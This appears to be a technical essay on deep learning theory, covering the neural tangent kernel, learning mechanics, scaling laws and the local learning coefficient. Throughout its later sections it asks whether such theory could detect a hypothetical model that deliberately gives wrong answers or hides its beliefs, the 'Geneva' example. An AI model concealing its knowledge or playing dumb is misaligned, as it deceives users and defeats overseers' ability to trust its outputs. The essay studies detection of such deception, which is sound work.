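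$$K(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \, \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Suppose the loss is half the squared error, added up over the training examples $x_j$ with right answers $y_j$. (The half is there only to cancel a factor of 2.) One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the output on any input $x$ by

$$f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x) = -\eta \sum_j K(x, x_j)\,\big(f_t(x_j) - y_j\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

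So each training example changes the output in proportion to its error and to its kernel value with $x$. The last term is a remainder that shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

The network $f(x) = abx$ is small enough to check by hand. Its hidden neuron multiplies the input by $a$, and its output neuron multiplies the result by $b$. The slope of the output is $bx$ with respect to $a$ and $ax$ with respect to $b$, so the kernel is $(a^2 + b^2)\,x x'$. Suppose both weights start at 1 and the only training example is $x = 1$, with the right answer 2. The kernel starts at 2, the output is 1, and the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the equation gives a predicted rise in the output of 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 after one step. Both weights actually move to 1.1 and the output rises to 1.21, and the extra 0.01 is the remainder. The same step raises the output for $x = 3$ from 3 to 3.63,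 exactly three times as much, because the kernel between 3 and 1 is three times as large.

The two weights get identical updates, so they stay equal, and training ends when both reach √2, about 1.41. By then the kernel has grown from 2 to 4, so an error of a given size changes the output more than it did at the start. If the steps are tiny and we measure training time as the number of steps times the learning rate, the output reaches 1.98 at time 1.15. With the kernel held at 2, it would have reached 1.98 at time 1.96.

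Now give the network $n$ hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i x$$

Dividing by √n is the standard way to keep random starting outputs from growing with the width. Let every weight start at 1 or −1, with the signs chosen so that the output for $x = 1$ is again 1. With 100 neurons, for example, the two weights agree in sign for 55 neurons and disagree for 45. The kernel again starts at 2. When the steps are tiny, one can show that $K^2 - 4f^2/n$ stays constant during training, so once the output has reached 2, the kernel is

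$$K = \sqrt{4 + \frac{12}{n}}$$

This gives 4 for one neuron, as before, but 2.03 for 100 neurons and 2.0003 for 10,000. The widest of these networks has 20,000 weights, two for each neuron. Each of its weights changes by only about half a percent, but together these changes double the output. At infinite width the kernel doesn't change at all.

With a frozen kernel we can predict the trained network without training it. If there is one training example, $x_1$, the final output on any input is

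$$f_{\text{end}}(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{K(x, x_1)}{K(x_1, x_1)}\,\big(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\big)$$

For $x = 3$ in the toy network, this gives 3 + (6/2) × 1 = 6, which is right because the network has learned to double its input. With more examples, the formula needs a matrix of kernel values but works the same way. The network fits every training example perfectly and predicts outputs for new inputs using a measure of similarity that was fixed before training.

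### What the book derives

The most practical results in the book are about learning rates. The equation above multiplies the learning rate by the kernel. If that product grows with the width of the network, the steps overshoot, and if it shrinks, nothing gets trained. Under ordinary gradient descent with the book's starting weights, the kernel grows in proportion to the width. A developer could compensate by dividing the learning rate by the width, but then the biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums) would hardly train. Roberts and Yaida instead divide the learning rate of each layer's weights, but not of its biases, by the width of the layer before it.

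Roberts and Yaida derive rules for depth by requiring that no layer dominate training. For networks that use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, all learning rates should be divided by the number of layers. For networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the biases in the tenth layer should get a tenth of the learning rate of those in the first, while the weights need no adjustment for depth. They wonder whether practitioners came to prefer ReLU partly because one learning rate suits all of its layers.

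The book also explains why a network can be too deep for its width. The finite-width corrections depend on the ratio $r = L/n$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the number of neurons in each layer. At $r = 0$, the neurons don't influence one another's learning and the infinite-width description is accurate. If $r$ is small but not zero, as in a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, the neurons interact and the first correction describes them well. If $r$ is large, the networks in the ensemble behave chaotically and differ so much from one another that no simple description covers them. The best ratio is somewhere in between and depends on the activation function. The book estimates it using information theory. Developers can raise the best ratio by adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

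The same ratio controls representation learning. A network with a frozen kernel keeps the random features it started with and can only combine them in different proportions. At finite width the kernel changes during training, and Roberts and Yaida trace this to a further quantity, which governs how the kernel changes just as the kernel governs how the output changes. Its typical effect is proportional to $L/n$. The theory therefore treats representation learning as a small correction to a network that has none, which seems an odd way to describe something Roberts and Yaida consider essential to deep learning.

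The book is also limited mainly to the simplest kind of network, in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, although its authors expect the method to extend to other designs. They say they checked their formulas by experiment but left out the plots because, in their view, anyone can easily repeat the checks. Readers therefore have to run the experiments themselves to see how well the approximation works.

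### Five lines of evidence

Five years later, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that results like these belong to an emerging science, which they call learning mechanics. The 14 authors, who include Jacot, work on this theory, so the paper is partly an argument for their own field. They want a theory that predicts averages and other coarse quantities, as physics does for gases, and that experiments can prove wrong. They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

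Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions like ReLU. The smallest example is $f(x) = abx$. Suppose we train two copies from an output of 0.01, one towards a target of 4 and the other towards 1. The kernel is tiny at first, so both start slowly. The first gets halfway to its target at time 0.75, when the second has only reached 0.04. The second gets halfway at time 2.3. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that a large deep linear network can split into many independent pieces that behave like this, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. The network learns the patterns in order, from strongest to weakest.

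Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones, so the toy model captures some of their behavior. But the exact solution requires carefully chosen starting weights and very regular data, and a deep linear network can learn only linear functions of its input. Networks with a frozen kernel can learn complicated functions, but they can't change their features. Theorists have solved a few special cases that avoid both limitations, but nobody has found a general solution.

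Research on limits such as infinite width has also shown that infinitely wide networks can learn features, depending on how they are scaled. In the wide version of the toy, suppose we divide by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$ and raise the learning rate in proportion to the width. The output then starts near zero, and the weights have to move much further to bring it to 2. The kernel grows from 2 to about 4.5 at any width. A neuron's two weights roughly double if they have the same sign and roughly halve if they have opposite signs. Theorists call this kind of training "rich", and call training "lazy" when the weights barely move. Roberts and Yaida's claim that infinite width rules out representation learning is therefore true for the scaling they chose, but not for infinite width in general.

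The same contrast shows up in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grow and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly move. The loss falls in both cases, so one could not tell from the loss alone that only the first network has found the structure of the task.

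Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones, just as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and admit that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. It would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

### Laws, settings and similarities

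The third line of evidence consists of regularities that researchers found by measurement. The best known are neural scaling laws. Within a family of similar networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, with the same kind of law for the amount of data and the amount of computing:

$$L(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, doubling the network would cut the loss by about 7%, and halving the loss would take a network about 1,000 times as large. Developers use such laws to decide how to divide their computing power between bigger networks and more data.

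Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Some theorists point to the number of dimensions along which the data actually varies, and others to the way tasks divide into common and rare parts, but the architecture and the training algorithm may matter too. No theory can reliably predict the exponents of realistic networks in advance. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which astronomers used long before Newton explained them. Scaling laws are therefore a good reason to expect a theory, but they are not yet one themselves, and a developer who relies on them is extrapolating an observed trend.

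Theorists have done better with another regularity, which concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. If a weight is near the bottom of a bowl with curvature $s$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies its distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta s$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 210, this factor is −1.1, so the weight overshoots and lands further away on the other side. Training in such a bowl is therefore unstable whenever the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 here. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify images, using the whole training set at each step, and found that the sharpness climbed to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed there. Later work explained that it stays there because the bowl isn't perfect in a real network, and the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.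 Theory doesn't yet explain why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks.

Theory has been most useful to developers in the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the width. To find a good learning rate, developers usually train a network many times with different values, which nobody can afford to do with the largest models. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate for a small network is wrong for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote the learning rate as

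$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot n^{c}$$

and worked out which exponents $c$ keep the features changing at a healthy pace as the width $n$ grows. They call the resulting set of rules the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. They tested it on transformers, the design behind today's language models, with a range of widths. Under the usual settings the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider. Under μP it hardly moved, so a developer can tune a cheap, narrow network and reuse the value of $\eta_0$ for an expensive one.

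This is a much stronger success than a fitted curve, because the calculation came from theory and developers can use it to make choices they would not otherwise have made. But the calculation describes networks whose width approaches infinity, and real models are far from that limit. Whether the method works depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width grows, and researchers have only begun to explain why they stop changing so quickly.

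Networks that differ in design often end up alike. Diffusion models make images by gradually removing noise. When researchers gave the same noise to several diffusion models with quite different architectures, the models produced nearly identical images. Other researchers found that as language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of models trained on images. If many systems behave in the same way, a theory can ignore most of the details that distinguish them. The evidence about representations is weaker, though, because work from 2026 found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers compare the networks' activations.

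### Is the obstacle complexity or opacity?

Simon and colleagues write that the main obstacle to a theory "is not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They argue that nothing about training is hidden. Biologists and economists have to infer the rules of the systems they study, while anyone who trains a network has written down the architecture, data, loss and update rule, can record every weight and activation at every step, and can repeat the experiment as often as they like. Simon and colleagues attribute the complexity to the data and to the way these simple ingredients interact among billions of weights.

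The facts are right, but the contrast depends on using "opacity" to mean that something is concealed. If a method is opaque whenever people find its outcomes hard to understand, as Beisbart proposed, then complexity is a cause of opacity. Simon and colleagues introduce deep learning as famously a black box and the most inscrutable method in machine learning. They accept that people currently fail to understand networks, but deny that anything prevents people from learning how they work. This is a reason for optimism about opacity in the theory sense, though not necessarily in the belief sense.

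Many researchers doubt that such a theory is possible or worth the effort, and Simon and colleagues answer several of their objections. One is that clever people have searched for decades without finding it. They reply that large networks are recent, so theorists have had the most informative systems to experiment on for only a few years. The field has also grown and drawn in physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, and other major sciences took decades to develop. This shows that past failure doesn't rule out a theory, but it doesn't make success likely, since a field with no theory to find could also grow and produce interesting measurements.

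A more specific objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared to large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that theory will take a long time to reach language models. For now they hope for "local theories" of individual parts. μP is a good example, since it helps people train large models without explaining what those models do. They add that finding the right basic objects can help other fields before the theory is complete, just as knowing that matter consists of atoms did.

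Others object that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which equations about weights are too fine-grained to describe. Proponents of learning mechanics reply that deep learning can be studied at several levels, as living things are. Learning mechanics would be the physics, interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals the psychology. They concede that their own level is the furthest from psychology. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that people worried about a model's goals may have to wait for someone to connect the levels.

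Some say we need a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning, because networks mostly reflect the data they learn from. Simon and colleagues think we need both, and they count the study of data as part of their project.

The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. The paper answers that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to suddenly solve the problem by itself, and that experts will probably work alongside it for some time. It also argues that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems, unless they are willing to let those systems police themselves. The argument about oversight is the strongest of these, because it would hold even if an AI found the theory first. The paper offers little support for its forecast that AI is unlikely to find the theory alone.

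The paper acknowledges that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in their daily work. Its examples of useful theory are scaling laws, μP, some optimizers (the algorithms that turn slopes into weight updates), and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to estimate which training examples influenced an output. This is a short list for a field this old, especially since the scaling laws came from experiments.

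### What is missing for language models

The theory explains least about the systems that people worry about most. The book's calculations are for plain networks, while a transformer also contains attention layers, which let it use earlier words when processing each word. Many large models also include "experts", blocks of neurons of which only a few are active at a time. Such a model can grow in the number of attention heads, the length of its text, or the number and size of its experts. Theorists have studied what happens as some of these quantities grow without bound, but they don't yet know how these limits interact. How to treat depth is unsettled even for simpler networks with residual connections. There are two reasonable ways to scale down each layer's contribution as layers are added. They lead to different trained networks, and it isn't clear which better describes the networks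 used in practice.

Infinite width is also a poor match for how people train language models. If a network grows without limit while its training data stays fixed, it can memorise all of it, and the scaling laws across model sizes disappear. To recover them, theorists have to let the data and the network grow together, which makes the mathematics harder.

No one can explain why some optimizers work better than others. In language model training, methods that adapt the size of each update, such as Adam and Muon, consistently beat plain stochastic gradient descent, which follows slopes computed from small random batches of data. Much of the theory describes an even simpler case, in which every step uses the whole dataset. Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards rather than right answers, still has no general solvable model.

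The frozen kernel may be more realistic for fine-tuning, when developers train a finished language model a little further on a particular task. Some recent evidence suggests that the weights move so little during this stage that the linear equations nearly hold. But a kernel computed at that point depends on everything the model learned earlier, which the theory doesn't describe.

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within a decade. Two of them matter especially for language models. One is to define a feature precisely, since researchers agree only that a network which learns features must change its activations during training. The other is to describe natural data. Theorists know that word frequencies in many languages follow a power law, and that text contains phrases nested within phrases. They don't know which of these regularities a language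 model learns, or in what order, so they usually calculate with artificial data that is much simpler than real text.

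## Does a theory of training tell us what one trained model believes?

Solving all ten of the open problems that Simon and colleagues list would not be enough to tell theorists whether a model that names Geneva as the Swiss capital is mistaken or deliberately answering wrongly. The theory's predictions would also have to hold for this particular model, not only for most models trained like it. And they would have to cover what the model takes to be true as well as how well it does on average.

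Simon and colleagues claim neither. They prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case, but a developer who fears that a model is hiding something is asking about a worst case.

### From many networks to one

A theory of ensembles can be exact and still not determine what one network outputs, as the formula for a network with a frozen kernel shows. After training, every network in the ensemble gives the right answer on the training example. But training doesn't change the output on an input whose kernel with that example is zero, so each network keeps the output its random starting weights gave. If these outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a theorist could predict both numbers correctly and still not know whether a particular network outputs 1.7 or −0.4.

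The theorist could get the 1.7 by putting that network's own starting weights into the formula. But nobody has such a formula for realistic networks that learn features, and following their training step by step on a computer would just be training them again. It would also yield only the output, which we already have in the Geneva case. (Some theories take a single trained model as their object and so avoid this step.)

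Predictions about an ensemble can still be good evidence about one member. If nearly every network trained on a given body of text represents Bern as the Swiss capital, a particular one probably does too. The inference is weakest for traits that vary from network to network. A theory might correctly predict that one training run in a thousand produces a deceptive model. That would help a developer decide how thoroughly to check, but the developer would still have to find out whether a given model is deceptive.

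A better theory could also narrow the ensemble by accounting for the exact training data. In Imbue's interview, Daniel Kunin stresses the value of knowing how particular documents influenced the finished model. If a few hundred documents had taught a model to play dumb, such a theory might identify them. This is probably the most direct route from a theory of training to one model's beliefs, although it wouldn't help if the difference between models came from their random starting weights.

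### Why a gas is easier

A gas with many molecules is easier to describe than one with few because random differences between the molecules cancel. The typical relative fluctuation in a quantity like pressure shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of molecules, so it is about 10% for 100 molecules and one part in ten billion for $10^{20}$. An engineer who designs a boiler can ignore individual molecules because the force on the wall is the sum of all their impacts, and a molecule moving several times faster than average makes no noticeable difference to that sum.

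People who use a language model get one answer at a time, not the sum of its behaviours, and one false answer can do serious harm if the question is whether a valve is closed. Trained neurons are also less alike than molecules. Simon and colleagues note that when a wide network learns features, groups of its neurons specialise in different features of the data, so a small group could produce a behaviour that hardly involves the rest. Simon says in the Imbue interview that the infinite-size description may not fit networks in every way because they do so many things, though he expects it to be informative about a model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000.

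*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic 2026 essay by a theorist, explains universality as the washing away of microscopic details. For example, magnets and water behave in similar ways near a critical point even though they are made of different things. A theory of training that leaves out such details would also leave out a model's lie if the lie is one of them.

Physicists also study properties that depend on the details. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to the paper by Simon and colleagues, noted that behaving like a gas is a highly generic property, whereas the load at which a piece of material breaks can depend on the particular sample. The commenter thought that properties of neural networks lie on a spectrum between the two. Fracture seems the better comparison for what one trained model believes. Physicists can calculate how long a crack must be before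 it spreads under a given load, which is very useful to an inspector, but the inspector still has to examine the actual beam for cracks.

### How little a rare answer changes the loss

The quantity that researchers predict best, the loss, is an average over a huge amount of text as well. Suppose the question about the Swiss capital comes up once in every 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the answer is a single token. An honest model gives "Bern" a probability of 0.99, and a model that is playing dumb gives it 0.01. The loss on that token rises from 0.01 to 4.61. Averaged over all 10 million tokens, the increase is

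$$\Delta L = \frac{\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.01}{10^7} = \frac{\ln 99}{10^7} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-7} \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.)

A scaling law could not reveal such a change. Researchers fit the law to small training runs and extrapolate, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the uncertainty grows with the distance from those runs. Estimating the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, adds more uncertainty. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted one model's average error on a set of tasks to within 0.05%, and another's to within 3.6%. Those figures are for task performance, but even a forecast that predicted a loss of 2 nats to within 0.05% could be off by 0.001 nats, about 2,200 times the effect of the Geneva answer. A model could pretend not to know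 the answers to 2,000 equally rare questions, and its loss would still be within the margin of error.

Ordinary choices in training change the loss much more than that. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with many randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. Even at 134 million weights, only 28.1% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. That threshold is about 150,000 times the Geneva effect, and more when measured per token, since a token usually contains several characters. They had to try 256 configurations at each scale to get an accurate scaling law, and found no usable law with 4 or 16.

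Randomness in training also limits what a theory can tell us about one model. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescaled the loss curves of models of different sizes so that they all ended at the same point. With a suitable learning rate schedule, the curves differed by less than the noise between runs with different random seeds. A theory of averages might explain this impressive regularity. But the noise between seeds is almost certainly far larger than 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ nats, so even someone who knew the universal curve perfectly could not use it to find one rare answer.

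The question about Switzerland is too rare for the model's answer to show up in its average loss, but a tester who asks it directly will see the loss on that question change by 4.6 nats. A trillion tokens of training text would also contain the question 100,000 times, which is plenty for a large model to learn from. Still, the tester has to think of the question, and then learns only that the model answers "Geneva". A model that is mistaken and a model that knows the right answer but hides it could give every token the same probability, so their losses would be identical however precisely they were measured.

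It is less clear how much the average loss leaves out about ordinary abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, but they also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tested formulas that predict a model's accuracy on particular tasks from its average loss. Although the formulas were given the true loss, a neural network trained to make the same predictions was more accurate on new seeds, data and architectures. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues are right, two models with the same data and equal losses should be about equally good at geography. One could still give a rare false answer, because a geography test score is also an average.

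### How theory could help interpretability

jem-mosig's argument that a lie detector needs a definition of lying, and so needs theory, is a serious reply to all this. A detector developed by trial and error might respond to something that usually accompanies lies, such as the style of fiction, and without a definition it would be hard to say what the detector had missed. Researchers have this problem with simpler words already. Kunin says in the Imbue interview that theorists and interpretability researchers can mean very different things by "feature", "representation" and "circuit". *Thoughts on learning mechanics* gives a precedent from physics, where Lorentz and Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein found the right interpretation of it. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the steam engine, as Roberts and Yaida do, but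 to argue that people need a science of a technology to prevent disasters.

The argument shows that a lie detector needs good concepts, but not that a theory of training will supply them. None of the quantities in the current theory, such as the kernel or the sharpness, has any obvious connection to sincerity, and a definition of lying might come from philosophy or from experiments on models instead. Even with a perfect definition, we would still have to examine a particular model to find out whether it was lying.

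Simon and colleagues make a more specific proposal. They identify four assumptions on which interpretability research depends, often without stating them:

- Features correspond to directions in the network's activations (linearity).
- Each feature or circuit sits in a particular part of the network (locality).
- Each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs (sparsity).
- Complex computations are built out of simpler, modular ones (compositionality).

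They hope that theory can derive these assumptions from the training process and the data, or show where the assumptions fail. In the Geneva case, for example, researchers might use a probe to look for a direction that separates what the model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. If the model stores that distinction in some other form, the probe could find nothing even though the information is there. A theorem about when features are linear would help researchers decide how much to trust a negative result, although they would still have to run the probe on the model.

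Theory could also explain how mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues hope this will help interpretability the way evolution helps biology, where anatomy is easier to understand once we know how it arose. A small example comes from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers found that networks trained on such sums represent the numbers with waves of different frequencies, called Fourier features. Simon, Kunin and their collaborators later proved why these features should emerge in that setting. Kunin now wants to study other tasks whose right features are known, hoping that the same account of learning will also apply to tasks where they are unknown.

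Interpretability came first in this example, and Simon and colleagues say it has influenced theory in other cases too. Interpretability researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and theorists then tried to explain them. Interpretability researchers also pay close attention to the structure of the data, which theorists have tended to simplify away. So far, theory seems to have gained at least as much from interpretability as it has contributed.

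An average does occasionally reveal a mechanism. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports a link between events inside a network and a trend in its loss, and mentions only one earlier example of such a link. A mechanism can show up this way if it affects enough text to change the average, but a lie about Geneva affects too little.

The most promising reply comes from universality. Kunin says that different diffusion models produce matching images even when the models are large and trained on different datasets. If language models represent facts in equally similar ways, researchers could study how a model they have good reason to trust represents a capital city, then look for the same pattern in a model they suspect. If the model that answers "Geneva" represented Bern in that way, this would be good evidence that it was deliberately giving a wrong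 answer.

But nobody knows whether the similarity is close enough for this. Kunin warns in the Imbue interview that very different things can look alike in high dimensions, so researchers may be fooling themselves. The method would also be least reliable for models that hide their beliefs, the case that matters most, because the evidence comes from models trained in ordinary ways and a model that hides its beliefs may be unusual in other respects. Even if the similarity is real, researchers would still have to look inside the suspect model to use it.

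### Could interpretability succeed without a theory of training?

These replies give good reasons to think that theory would help, but none shows that it would be enough. Simon and colleagues accept this, writing that learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". As an example, they note that nobody can write down the function of the pixels that tells cats from dogs, which is why people train networks to do it. *Quick Paper Review* says there is no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithms any particular network has learned, let alone serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one.

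Whether theory is necessary is a separate question. Simon says in the Imbue interview that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but explaining why neurons fire without atomic physics would be impossible. That is a good reason to want both kinds of science, but people learned a lot about cognition before they could explain why neurons fire. Paul Broca linked damage in one part of the brain to the loss of speech in 1861, about 90 years before Hodgkin and Huxley explained the nerve impulse.

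*Quick Paper Review* argues that toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, have been more productive than all of deep learning theory. At least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them in production. One commenter defended the more sophisticated theory, arguing that its failure to connect with the leading models is informative because it suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. The reviewer doubted that discovering this required so much mathematics, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful.

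The success of the toy model of superposition suggests that a little theory about how networks represent things can help interpretability more than a much fuller theory of how they train. It doesn't show that interpretability can do without theory, because the toy model is itself a theory. Researchers could probably settle the Geneva question for some models without using learning mechanics, but they would find it harder to predict which models their method would fail on.

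## Which theories can be applied to a single trained model?

Learning mechanics mostly predicts averages over many networks, but some theories start from the weights of a single trained network. Singular learning theory describes how far those weights can change before the network performs worse. Influence functions estimate which training examples led to a particular answer. Computational mechanics describes what a network has to keep track of to predict its input well, and a fourth line of work uses explanations of a network to prove or estimate things about its behaviour. None of these approaches can yet show whether a model that names Geneva as the Swiss capital is mistaken or deliberately giving a wrong answer, and the reasons differ between them.

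### How much freedom do the weights have?

The toy network $f(x) = abx$ learned to double its input, and both of its weights ended at √2. Any other pair of weights whose product is 2, such as 1 and 2, would have worked equally well. If we plot $a$ against $b$, these pairs form a curve, and moving along it doesn't change the loss. Mathematicians call such solutions degenerate. Much of classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different models, which is false for neural networks. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models that break this assumption.

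The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define by a volume. Start at the trained weights, let the loss rise by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, and measure the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weight settings that stay within this limit. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

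(apart from a logarithmic factor that applies to some networks). If a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the acceptable settings fill a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1 and quartering the tolerance quarters the area. In the toy network, the loss is $(ab - 2)^2$ and the acceptable settings fill a thin strip along the curve. The strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 and quartering the tolerance only halves the area. A still more degenerate example from Lau and colleagues, $w_1^2 w_2^4$, has a $\lambda$ of 1/4.

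If the data determine every weight, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. It is lower when there are more ways to vary the weights without raising the loss, as *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) explains. $\lambda$ also measures complexity, because specifying the weights takes about $\lambda$ more bits each time the permitted error is halved. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a tiny network that has to compress six features into two numbers. $\lambda$ is 7 for a solution that represents five of the features, arranged in a pentagon, and 8.5 for one that represents all six in a hexagon. The difference is 1.5 because the sixth feature fixes three more parameters, each of which adds a half.

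The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After $n$ examples, most of the probability lies near the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the solution's loss. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a $\lambda$ that is 5 higher. It wins only once $0.01n$ exceeds $5 \ln n$, which happens at about 4,200 examples. With less data, the simpler solution is more probable. So a Bayesian learner should go through stages, in which a more complex and accurate solution replaces a simpler one.

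Developers train neural networks with gradient descent, which isn't Bayesian. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the theory's connection to stages in ordinary training conjectural. In practice, researchers treat the neighbourhood of one trained network as its own small Bayesian model, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls a "local Bayesian model".

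### Measuring the learning coefficient

Exact values are hard to derive even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, derives bounds and not exact values. For larger networks, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, a computer takes many small steps, each of which combines a step of gradient descent, a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

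$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\big(\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\big)$$

If small random changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the estimate is small. Lau and colleagues found it accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known from theory. They also trained an image classifier under different settings. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it did not distinguish the settings, but those that gave better accuracy on new images also gave lower estimates of $\lambda$.

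The estimate also tracks stages of training. In the toy model of superposition, the loss falls in steps while $\lambda$ rises in steps, as the free energy formula would suggest. Jesse Hoogland and others used changes in the estimate to detect when small transformers acquire in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Researchers can also calculate the coefficient for a single attention head, which helps separate heads with different roles.

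Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the estimate to models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. If $\lambda$ measures complexity, models with a higher $\lambda$ should be harder to compress. To test this, they rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of grid values a model needed rose linearly with the estimated $\lambda$ ($R^2 = 0.98$, where 1 is a perfect fit). Their derivation predicts a linear relationship for the logarithm of that number, but the two relationships look alike over a narrow range. They warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

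Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a harder test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They asked whether this geometry reveals which parts of a model do a particular job, in this case choosing the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Their model, Pythia-1B, has 144 components (attention heads and blocks of neurons). They first identified 26 that carry out the task by altering or removing components, then measured the geometry around every component at 154 points in training.

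Ji and colleagues got mixed results. When they nudged a component's weights at random, the size of the effect on the model's predictions rose and fell with the component's importance for the task, with a median correlation of 0.51 between the changes. But comparing each component's effect with the median importance across the whole model gave 0.50, so much of the correlation came from a trend that all the components shared. At the end of training, ranking the components by an estimate of $\lambda$ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified the circuit, this correlation fell to 0.16.

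They also found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change what the model predicts. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. At one representative setting, everything beyond curvature added 0.032%. This is a problem for singular learning theory, whose main advantage over older methods should be handling shapes that curvature misses, such as $w_1^2 w_2^4$. This is a single study of one model and one artificial task, but it suggests that the estimates for large models could be useful without being good estimates of $\lambda$.

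Even a perfect measurement of $\lambda$ wouldn't settle the Geneva question. A model that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one might need slightly more machinery than a model that lacks the right answer, but $\lambda$ is a single number for billions of weights and would barely differ between the two.

### What would different data have done?

Later work in the same programme gets more detail out of the same samples. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it can mean how much a material's magnetisation changes in a magnetic field. For a neural network, the outside influence is a small change in the training data. Let $\phi$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss when only one attention head may vary. If a fraction $h$ of the data is replaced by, say, computer code, the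 susceptibility is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle \phi \rangle}{\partial h} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

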